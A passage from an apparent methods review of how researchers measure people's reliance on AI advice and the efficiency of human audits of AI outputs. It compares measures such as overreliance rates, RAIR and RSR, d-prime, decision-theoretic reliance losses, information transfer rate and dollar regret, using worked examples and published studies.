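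Researchers use different denominators for overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the number of right first answers people changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the radiologist's overreliance rises from 4 of 38 (11%) to 9 of 38 (24%). One paper could report overreliance of 11% and another 50% for the same behaviour, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the formula.

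### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The radiologist's 50% overreliance includes six scans on which she had, on her own, made the same mistake as the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to counting such cases. They argue that there is a major ethical difference between an error the AI led someone into and one she would have made anyway. If her initial answer, the AI's answer and her final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

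They therefore use the two-step procedure and score only the cases where exactly one of the two was right at first. This gives two measures:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR (relative self-reliance) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines the scoring case by case. The first denominator includes every wrong first answer that was followed by correct advice, whatever the final answer. In a task with more than two options, someone who receives correct advice but switches from one wrong answer to another therefore counts as having failed to correct the mistake.

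With the explanation, the radiologist's RAIR rises from 12/24 = 0.50 to 20/24 = 0.83, and her RSR falls from 10/14 = 0.71 to 5/14 = 0.36. She corrects eight more of her own mistakes but gives up five more right answers. Her accuracy is three points higher, but accuracy counts all errors equally. If giving up a right answer is more than 1.6 times (8/5) as harmful as failing to correct a wrong one, she would be better off without the explanation.

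Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations with 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. According to the summary in *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. This outcome is better than the radiologist's because people corrected more of their mistakes without clearly giving up more right answers.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a result closer to her pattern. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher (99% confidence interval) when explanations included examples than when they only showed features. RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) with examples than with no explanation. Both intervals nearly reach zero, and the two comparisons have different baselines, so we can't tell from the study how many mistakes people corrected for each right answer they gave up.

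Both measures also count only a small share of each person's cases. In a study with 20 cases and the same proportions as the example, each person would average about five cases that count towards RAIR and three that count towards RSR. Some people would have none for one of the measures, which leaves that score undefined. The cases that count also differ between people. A skilled radiologist makes few mistakes for the AI to correct, and those few are probably on the hardest scans, so her RAIR is based on different scans from a beginner's.

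### Better discrimination or readier acceptance

The radiologist's two scores moved in opposite directions, as they would if she had simply become more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this willingness from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The theory assumes that each time the AI disagrees with her, she forms an impression of how convincing its answer is. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. She accepts every answer that is more convincing than some threshold. D-prime (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

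d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d-prime of 0. The threshold is minus the average of the two *z* values. A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the groups, and a lower one means the person accepts advice more readily.

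| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 12 of 24 (50%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 14 (29%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| d-prime | 0 − (−0.57) = 0.57 | 0.97 − 0.37 = 0.60 |
| Threshold | 0.28 | −0.67 |

Her discrimination hardly changed. Both values of d-prime correspond to an AUC of about 0.66. The explanation mainly lowered her threshold.

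Accepting more advice still raised her accuracy, because the AI was right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. If she and the AI had each been right in 19, the same acceptance rates would have lowered her accuracy by about half a point. She could have scored 80% by accepting every answer without looking at the scans, so reading the scans and the explanations added only one point.

D-prime assumes that the two groups form bell curves with the same spread. If they don't, d-prime can change even when only the threshold has moved. It is also infinite for anyone who accepts all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, which happens often when a study contains only a few AI errors. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count. D-prime is also imprecise in small samples. With 38 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for each of the radiologist's values extends roughly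 0.9 either side, so real data like hers could not rule out a large change in discrimination.

### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger sample. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 adverts with GPT-5.1's verdict, which was wrong on four of them. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. One group saw only the verdict, and a second also saw a written explanation. A third saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, and a fourth saw these assessments with an explanation of each.

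| What people saw with the verdict | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy | d-prime, calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Explanations significantly improved accuracy, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (one-sided P = 0.025). Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, so by that definition explanations made reliance more appropriate. But when they break the result down by whether the AI was correct, they find no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. With explanations, people accepted correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%, P = 0.007) and rejected incorrect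 advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%, P = 0.515). The differences in d-prime between arms could be due to chance.

The second comparison is less precise because each person saw 12 right verdicts and only four wrong ones, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in how often people catch errors. The evidence is clearer that people rejected too much advice overall. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, well above that of any arm.

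The d-prime values can't be compared with the radiologist's. Participants saw the verdict from the start, so "accepting" it includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. Someone who ignored the AI and judged 60% of the cars correctly would agree with 60% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives a d-prime of 0.51. When a study doesn't collect an answer before showing the verdict, d-prime partly measures how well people know the task. Arms can still be compared with each other, because random assignment gives them similar participants.

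When the two assessments agreed, seeing them separately made people accept more right advice but also more wrong advice, and both changes were significant. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them did not change what people decided. Mishra and colleagues conclude that visible agreement persuades people without helping them find errors. However, they had chosen the adverts so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. With most systems, agreement would probably be a sign that the answer is right, so people who took it as one may have been reasoning sensibly, even though they were mistaken about these 16 cars.

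### When it is rational to follow wrong advice

All the measures so far judge each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, which people don't know when they decide. If the AI is right in seven out of eight disagreements about sharp scans, and nothing sets the eighth apart, a radiologist should follow it on all eight. She will make one error, which RSR will count against her if her own answer was right, but any other policy would be worse on average. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI's errors are random, nobody can detect them, and the best policy is always to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. They intend their measures for tasks where a significant share of cases has systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise.

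*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. She must choose one of the two answers without knowing which, if either, is correct. She does know how often the person and the AI are each right on cases like this one, so she picks the answer with the better expected score.

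Suppose the radiologist's 38 disagreements with the AI depend on scan quality, which she can see.

| Scan | Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 16 | 14 | 2 | Follow the AI |
| Slightly blurred | 13 | 8 | 5 | Follow the AI |
| Badly blurred | 9 | 2 | 7 | Keep own answer |

The framework uses four scores, given here as right answers per 100 scans:

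- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI (80) and always keeping one's own answer (70), so it is 80.
- The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. She gets the 56 scans on which both are right, plus 14, 8 and 7 of the disagreements, which makes 85.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does. Without the explanation, the radiologist follows it in 16 disagreements. If these had been the 16 sharp scans, she would have scored 56 + 14 + 5 + 7 = 82. With the explanation she follows it 29 times, which is exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the score is 85.
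- Her actual scores are 78 and 81.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 5 points, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / gap

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / gap

The first is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

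| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (85 − 82) / 5 = 0.6 | (85 − 85) / 5 = 0 |
| Discrimination loss | (82 − 78) / 5 = 0.8 | (85 − 81) / 5 = 0.8 |

The explanation eliminated the reliance loss but didn't change the discrimination loss. Signal detection led to much the same diagnosis, but Guo and colleagues' method also measures how much each problem reduces the number of correct answers. The explanation also looks better under their method, because the radiologist followed the AI too rarely without the explanation and as often as she should with it, though often on the wrong scans.

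The ideal decision-maker would do badly on some of the usual measures, so a designer who tried to perfect those scores would make decisions worse. She follows the AI on two sharp and five slightly blurred scans where it is wrong and the radiologist is right. Her RSR is 7/14 = 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the radiologist without an explanation, even though she gets seven more scans right. Counting the six scans that both the AI and the radiologist get wrong, her overreliance is 13 of 20, or 65%.

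Guo and colleagues think this explains a contradiction in earlier research. When people using an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they have presumably followed it too rarely. Yet researchers who score such results case by case often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and they call this overreliance. In Guo and colleagues' framework, people overrely only if they follow the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker does.

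### Why explanations can't help an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues point out in a footnote that explanations would not change what their ideal decision-maker does. An explanation is derived from the case and the AI's answer. She has already seen both and knows everything they imply about who is likely to be right, so a heat map tells her nothing new. Explanations may still help real people, but only by making up for limits such as overlooking part of a scan or misjudging how often the AI fails on blurred ones. Because the benchmark stays at 85 in both arms, researchers can measure how much closer to it the explanation brings people.

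The argument depends on the person having all the information the AI has. If the AI's input includes an earlier scan that the radiologist doesn't have, and its explanation mentions that the lesion was already there two years ago, the explanation gives her new information about the case, which an ideal decision-maker could also use. Many real systems draw on records or documents that their users haven't read, so researchers should check what the AI had access to before assuming that the benchmark is the same with and without explanations.

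### What changes when old experiments are rescored

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, and the reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. However, this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their performance, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see which cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

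In the second, Lai and Tan had people spot fake hotel reviews with several kinds of AI assistance. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on always following it. No explanation could have helped people with the AI do much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing for that improvement. Researchers can check for this problem before recruiting the main sample by comparing the AI's answers with people's unaided answers from a pilot study.

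The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The radiologist's scans came in three kinds with several examples of each, but no two hotel reviews are the same. If the ideal decision-maker learns from the experiment's own data and each review appears only once, she effectively knows in hindsight who was right. In the radiologist's example, this would raise the benchmark from 85 to 94, because she would fail only on the six scans that the radiologist and the AI both got wrong. Guo and colleagues use this version for their main results, which exaggerates how much better people could have done. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives an estimate that is too low if anything, and say that it confirmed their conclusions.

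The method also requires people's answers without the AI, and it applies only when they choose between their own answer and the AI's. It does not yet cover a doctor who considers 10 units of insulin, sees an AI recommend 14 and settles on 12. For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's answer moved toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5. Like the switch rate, it doesn't measure whether the doctor should have changed her answer.

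### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

There are alternatives to Guo and colleagues' framework. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two used Cabitza and colleagues' dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. The table shows how each view would label the 100 decisions the radiologist made without the explanation.

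| First answer, advice, final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
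| Right, wrong, right | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The two views can use the same term with opposite meanings. When the radiologist corrects a mistake after receiving correct advice, the traditional view calls this appropriate reliance, while the dominance view calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Two further patterns are possible, in which a person changes an answer that the AI has confirmed, but the radiologist never does this.

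The choice of measures can also bias a study towards one conclusion. Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. In a study that reports only overreliance, anything that makes people accept less advice will look like an improvement, even if most of the advice they reject is correct.

According to Raees and Papangelis, the methods tested made reliance more appropriate in seven experiments, made it less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six. Methods that make people think harder before accepting advice tended to help, while explanations based on examples or features had no effect. These results are a weak basis for ranking the methods, because the experiments used different tasks and measures of success. The review also included only 22 of the 729 papers in its search results, because it excluded any that didn't measure appropriate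 reliance from behaviour.

Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures. As a simpler first step, researchers could publish the number of decisions in each of the eight patterns for every two-step study, by arm and by case. Readers could then calculate the agreement rate, overreliance by any formula, RAIR, RSR and d-prime. This approach would not work when the advice is a report or summary written by a language model, because people can accept part of it and there may be no single correct version.

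### Stated trust, and the effect of answering first

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured reliance and stated trust, and tested whether the two-step procedure changes either. Their 298 participants imagined working in a student support office and judged from 15 students' records whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave predictions, four of which were wrong. About half the participants saw the prediction from the start, and the others answered alone first. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted three details matching the prediction. Afterwards, everyone completed a trust questionnaire.

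Trust scores correlated weakly with reliance (r = 0.25 for both the agreement rate and the switch rate), so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in each. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as often. The agreement and switch rates correlated much more strongly with each other (r = 0.70), partly because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement.

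The true correlation between trust and reliance is probably somewhat higher than 0.25. Judging by the average rates, participants disagreed with the AI on only about six of the 15 students, and a switch rate based on so few decisions is noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between following the AI's advice and scores on a questionnaire about trust and the intention to rely on it, but that still explains only 18% of the variance.

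Spillner and colleagues found that answering first made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions (P = 0.001). The coefficient of 0.46 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.58, which would raise overreliance from 50% to about 61%. They had reason to expect the opposite, because answering first had reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues and had made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with an AI in another study. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion, but they didn't test this.

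The result may not hold elsewhere. It comes from the same four wrong predictions for every participant, which the researchers chose at random rather than taking them from a real model's mistakes. Participants earned a flat £3 however well they did. The study's measure of overreliance also includes mistakes that people would have made without the advice.

Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis covers an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. One group answered before seeing an AI's prediction and again afterwards, while the other saw the prediction from the start. The group that answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This means they followed the AI closer to the right number of times but were no better at choosing which cases to follow it on.

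Asking for a first answer may also change the effect of an explanation. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings were higher with explanations than without when people answered first (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), and lower when they didn't (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either case. Researchers can't calculate RAIR, RSR or the switch rate for participants who see the advice immediately, but they can still compare their accuracy, overreliance and underreliance with those of other groups.

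## Measuring how efficiently people audit AI outputs

Some people who audit an AI accept or reject outputs from a queue, like a fraud analyst working through payments that a model has scored. Researchers measure how quickly and accurately they judge each output. Other auditors have no queue and must search the system for failures. Nobody knows how many failures exist, so researchers count the ones these auditors find.

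| Type of audit | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Time per case | Doesn't show whether the verdicts are right |
| Queue | Errors caught per hour | Leaves out false alarms and depends on how many errors the queue contains |
| Queue | Accuracy at a fixed time limit | May come out differently with another limit |
| Open search | Distinct failures found per hour | Doesn't show how serious the failures are or how many remain |

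The number of errors a person catches per hour depends on how many of the outputs are wrong, so researchers can compare it only between sets of outputs with the same error rate. Suppose a checker reviews 30 outputs an hour and catches half of the errors. She catches three errors an hour if 20% of the outputs are wrong, but only 0.3 if 2% are wrong. She could also catch every error by rejecting every output, so researchers need to report how many correct outputs she rejects.

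### The information transfer rate

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine speed and accuracy in one number:

information transfer rate = *I*(person's answers; correct answers) / average time per answer

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another:

*I*(*H*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *y*) × log₂ [*p*(*h*, *y*) / (*p*(*h*) × *p*(*y*))]

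Here *p*(*h*, *y*) is the share of cases on which the person answers *h* and the correct answer is *y*, and *p*(*h*) and *p*(*y*) are the overall shares of those answers. On a yes/no task where half the correct answers are "yes", perfect answers provide 1 bit per case and random guesses provide 0. Someone who is right 80% of the time on both the "yes" and the "no" cases provides 0.28 bits per case.

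Schmidt and Biessmann also calculate the rate using the model's predictions instead of the correct answers, and treat the result as a measure of how well people intuitively understand the model.

In their experiments, crowdworkers sorted book descriptions into nine categories or judged whether film reviews were positive. Some workers saw texts with three highlighted words, which either LIME or a simpler method called COVAR had picked as most important to a model's prediction. COVAR ranks words by how closely their presence tracks the model's predictions across many texts. Workers never saw the predictions. Timing started when they clicked a button to reveal the text.

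| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: correct labels | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: seconds per label | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Books: bits per second, against correct labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Films: correct labels | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Films: seconds per label | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Films: bits per second, against correct labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

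Highlights made workers faster and more accurate. On film reviews, COVAR more than doubled the information transfer rate, which Schmidt and Biessmann describe as more than doubling audit productivity. But the number of correct labels per minute rose by only 45%, from 5.3 to 7.6. The two figures differ because mutual information rises steeply with accuracy. Increasing accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% raises the information in each label by more than half. On books, the information transfer rate rose by 19% and the number of correct labels per minute by 14%.

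It is also hard to call this task an audit, because the workers had no AI answers to check. They labelled texts using hints from a model that was right about 87% of the time on film reviews, more often than the workers were. Such hints could help someone who learned nothing about the model. The choice of highlighted words does seem to have mattered, because random highlights lowered the rate on books by 4.5% compared with no highlights, although this result comes from a separate experiment.

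If workers had seen the model's predictions and accepted each one after one second, they would have caught none of its errors. They would still have been right on 87% of film reviews and scored 0.44 bits per second, about seven times the best result in the experiment.

### The trust ratio

Schmidt and Biessmann use the two versions of the rate to detect excessive trust:

trust ratio = rate measured against the model's predictions / rate measured against the correct answers

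A ratio above 1 means people's answers match the model's predictions more closely than they match the truth. On film reviews, the ratio was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR, so Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that COVAR made people trust the model too much. On books, the ratio stayed at about 0.95 in all three conditions.

They argue that the ratio also reflects how long people take to decide, which matters because a sceptical person might slow down on doubtful cases. But both rates are divided by the same average time, so time cancels out and the ratio depends only on the answers.

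A threshold of 1 is also lenient. On a yes/no task, matching the model and being right differ only when the model is wrong, so the ratio passes 1 roughly when people repeat more than half of the model's errors. With LIME the ratio was just below 1, which means that people repeated nearly half of the errors. They would probably have made some of those mistakes anyway, since the ratio was 0.71 without highlights. The share of the model's errors that people repeat, reported with and without the explanation, would be easier to interpret.

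### How much accuracy is worth a minute

Suppose people do a balanced yes/no task with either a longer or a shorter explanation. With the longer one they get 80% right and take 10 seconds per case, and with the shorter one they get 75% right and take 6 seconds.

| | Longer explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Time per case | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Information per case | 0.278 bits | 0.189 bits |
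| Information transfer rate | 0.028 bits per second | 0.031 bits per second |
| Time for 300 cases | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Errors in 300 cases | 60 | 75 |

The shorter explanation has the better rate. It saves 20 minutes on 300 cases and leads to 15 more errors, or one extra error for every 80 seconds saved. That may be a good bargain when sorting film reviews, but probably not when reading scans. Any single ratio has an exchange rate between time and errors built into it, and there is no reason why this should match what errors cost in a particular job. (Mutual information doesn't even distinguish 80% accuracy from 20%, because someone who is reliably wrong is just as informative as someone who is reliably right.)

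Researchers can report speed and accuracy separately and let readers weigh them, or they can state how much time an error counts for. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did the latter in an experiment where language models reviewed AI-written drafts. The reviewers' instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line of a draft counted as 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, switching near that point. The reviewers had been told the error rate, which human checkers usually have to guess.

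The same experiment also varied how many lookups the reviewers could make. They caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. User studies could similarly test people at several time limits. An explanation that points to the most doubtful line might help a lot when people have time for only one lookup, but make no difference when they can check everything.

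When one arm of a study is both faster and more accurate, there is no need to weigh speed against accuracy. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Their 125 participants each checked ten step-by-step solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the wrong step.

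| Format of the reasoning | Errors detected | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem and a colour for each quantity, so the improvement over plain text may not come from the diagram or the code itself. Because everyone saw the reasoning in some form, the study can't show whether seeing it helps people check answers.

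Zhou and colleagues also drew the solutions from a pool of 450 with planted errors and 50 correct ones. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, as they did in Epping and colleagues' experiments, so the advantage of a diagram could be larger or smaller with a more realistic share of errors.

### Fraud review with half the payments fraudulent

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much the choice of measure matters. The analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer, whose model gives each payment a risk score. The retailer automatically approves low-scoring payments and declines high-scoring ones, and analysts review most of the rest.

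*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier experiment. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. They were then also shown the risk score, and finally an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

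| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

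The explanations seem to have restored some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. But the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, and analysts were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw neither score nor explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the later experiment, describe the gain as significant, but Jesus and colleagues do not claim that it was.

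With only the score, the analysts were about as accurate as random guessing, but they decided faster, so they made more correct decisions per minute than with only the details (0.69 against 0.63). A researcher who measured only correct decisions per minute would have recommended showing the score.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score did badly because the experiment used only payments near the model's decision threshold, where the model is least certain. The analysts also went through the three stages in the same order, so some of the time they saved may have come from practice.

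### Fraud review with real fraud rates and costs

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the task closer to the analysts' actual job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's review queue, and analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of deciding. The study had seven arms with 500 payments each, and two of the arms used sham explanations.

They also weighed errors by money, using a measure called percent dollar regret. This is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through the analysts' errors. Take a payment of $100. If it is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the retailer earns $100 now and an estimated $300 from the customer's later purchases. If she blocks it, Amarasinghe and colleagues assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, for an expected loss of 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 ×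 $300 = $80. If the payment is fraudulent and she approves it, they put the loss at $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods and longer-term effects such as attracting more fraud. With these estimates:

percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

Missing a fraudulent payment therefore costs almost four times as much as blocking a legitimate payment of the same size. Escalated payments count as correct decisions, but each adds ten minutes to the total time because the senior analyst may have to do research or contact the customer. The last column of the table subtracts those ten minutes.

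| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Dollar regret | Escalated | Time per payment | Time without the ten-minute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 seconds | 38 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 seconds | 48 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 seconds | 49 seconds |
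| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 seconds | 42 seconds |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 seconds | 49 seconds |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 seconds | 53 seconds |

The score cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds (P = 0.0001) and raised accuracy (P = 0.03), but dollar regret hardly changed. Analysts caught about the same share of fraud as before. Their accuracy rose because they blocked fewer legitimate payments, an error that costs less than missing fraud.

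About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer payments. Analysts' own time per payment fell by only about 6 seconds, so the size of the saving depends mostly on how accurate the ten-minute estimate for an escalation is. Practice could also explain some of the saving, since the analysts again saw only the details first.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that adding explanations slowed the analysts down again, by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (P = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (P = 0.03). LIME added about 6 seconds, which the paper does not report as significant. None of the explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught. Practice can't explain the slowdown, because the explanations came after the stage with the score alone. The slowdown may be smaller in everyday work, though, because some analysts seem to have checked the explanations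 against the payment details more carefully than usual.

### Why the most accurate arm had the worst regret

Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy of any arm and the highest dollar regret. They approved more payments than analysts who saw only the score, so they blocked fewer legitimate payments (8.0% against 12.0%) but also caught less fraud (38.7% against 49.3%). This raised their accuracy because 85% of payments were legitimate. Someone who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, more than any arm, but would lose about 13% of revenue if all payments had the same value.

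Changing only the fraud rate can reverse which display gives higher accuracy. If half the payments had been fraudulent, as in the earlier experiment, and analysts with each display had still caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments, accuracy would have been about 65% with LIME and 69% with the score alone.

This shows that accuracy is a poor measure for the task, but it is weak evidence that LIME harms decisions. No difference in regret between arms was significant, and each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so missing a few large ones could have changed the result. With TreeSHAP, analysts caught almost the same share of fraud as with LIME and blocked more legitimate payments, yet their regret was about two points lower. This difference probably comes from the value of the payments they got wrong.

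If LIME really is worse, it might be because its explanations are repetitive. Jesus and colleagues found that one feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45%. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which simulated users on the same fraud task, points out that a feature that appears in nearly every explanation is unlikely to help anyone tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

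The costs used to calculate regret are rough estimates based on past transactions and conversations with the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recalculated regret with many other values, for example with a missed fraud costing from one to six times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference between arms. The analysts also said that managers change their goals with the season and the client, so no fixed set of costs would always be appropriate.

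### What the sham explanations added

One sham arm listed randomly chosen features of the payment, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. Regret and accuracy were about the same with the sham explanations as with the real ones, so there is no sign that the content of the real explanations improved decisions.

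The analysts reported significantly less confidence in their decisions with the shams than with the real explanations. They also rated the available information as worse with the shams than with no explanation, although they still had all the payment details and the score. With the real explanations, they said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had measured only confidence, the real explanations would have looked useful.

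The sham arms came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. One analyst did report no longer using explanations that made no sense. The paper also cites the fact that analysts were 11 seconds faster with random features than with TreeSHAP, but this is entirely because they escalated fewer payments with random features. Without the ten-minute penalty, they spent about as long on payments with random features as on payments with real explanations.

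In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations they could check quickly against the rest of the data, and for the past accuracy of similar explanations. One analyst suggested putting all the important details in a single window to avoid scrolling. This might save more time than a better explanation method, and researchers could test it with the same study design.

### Professionals checking AI-written text and code

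Studies of professionals who check AI-written text or code often measure time or accuracy, but not both. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient. In a separate 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Some of the time saved in practice may therefore come from inadequate checking, but neither result alone can show this.

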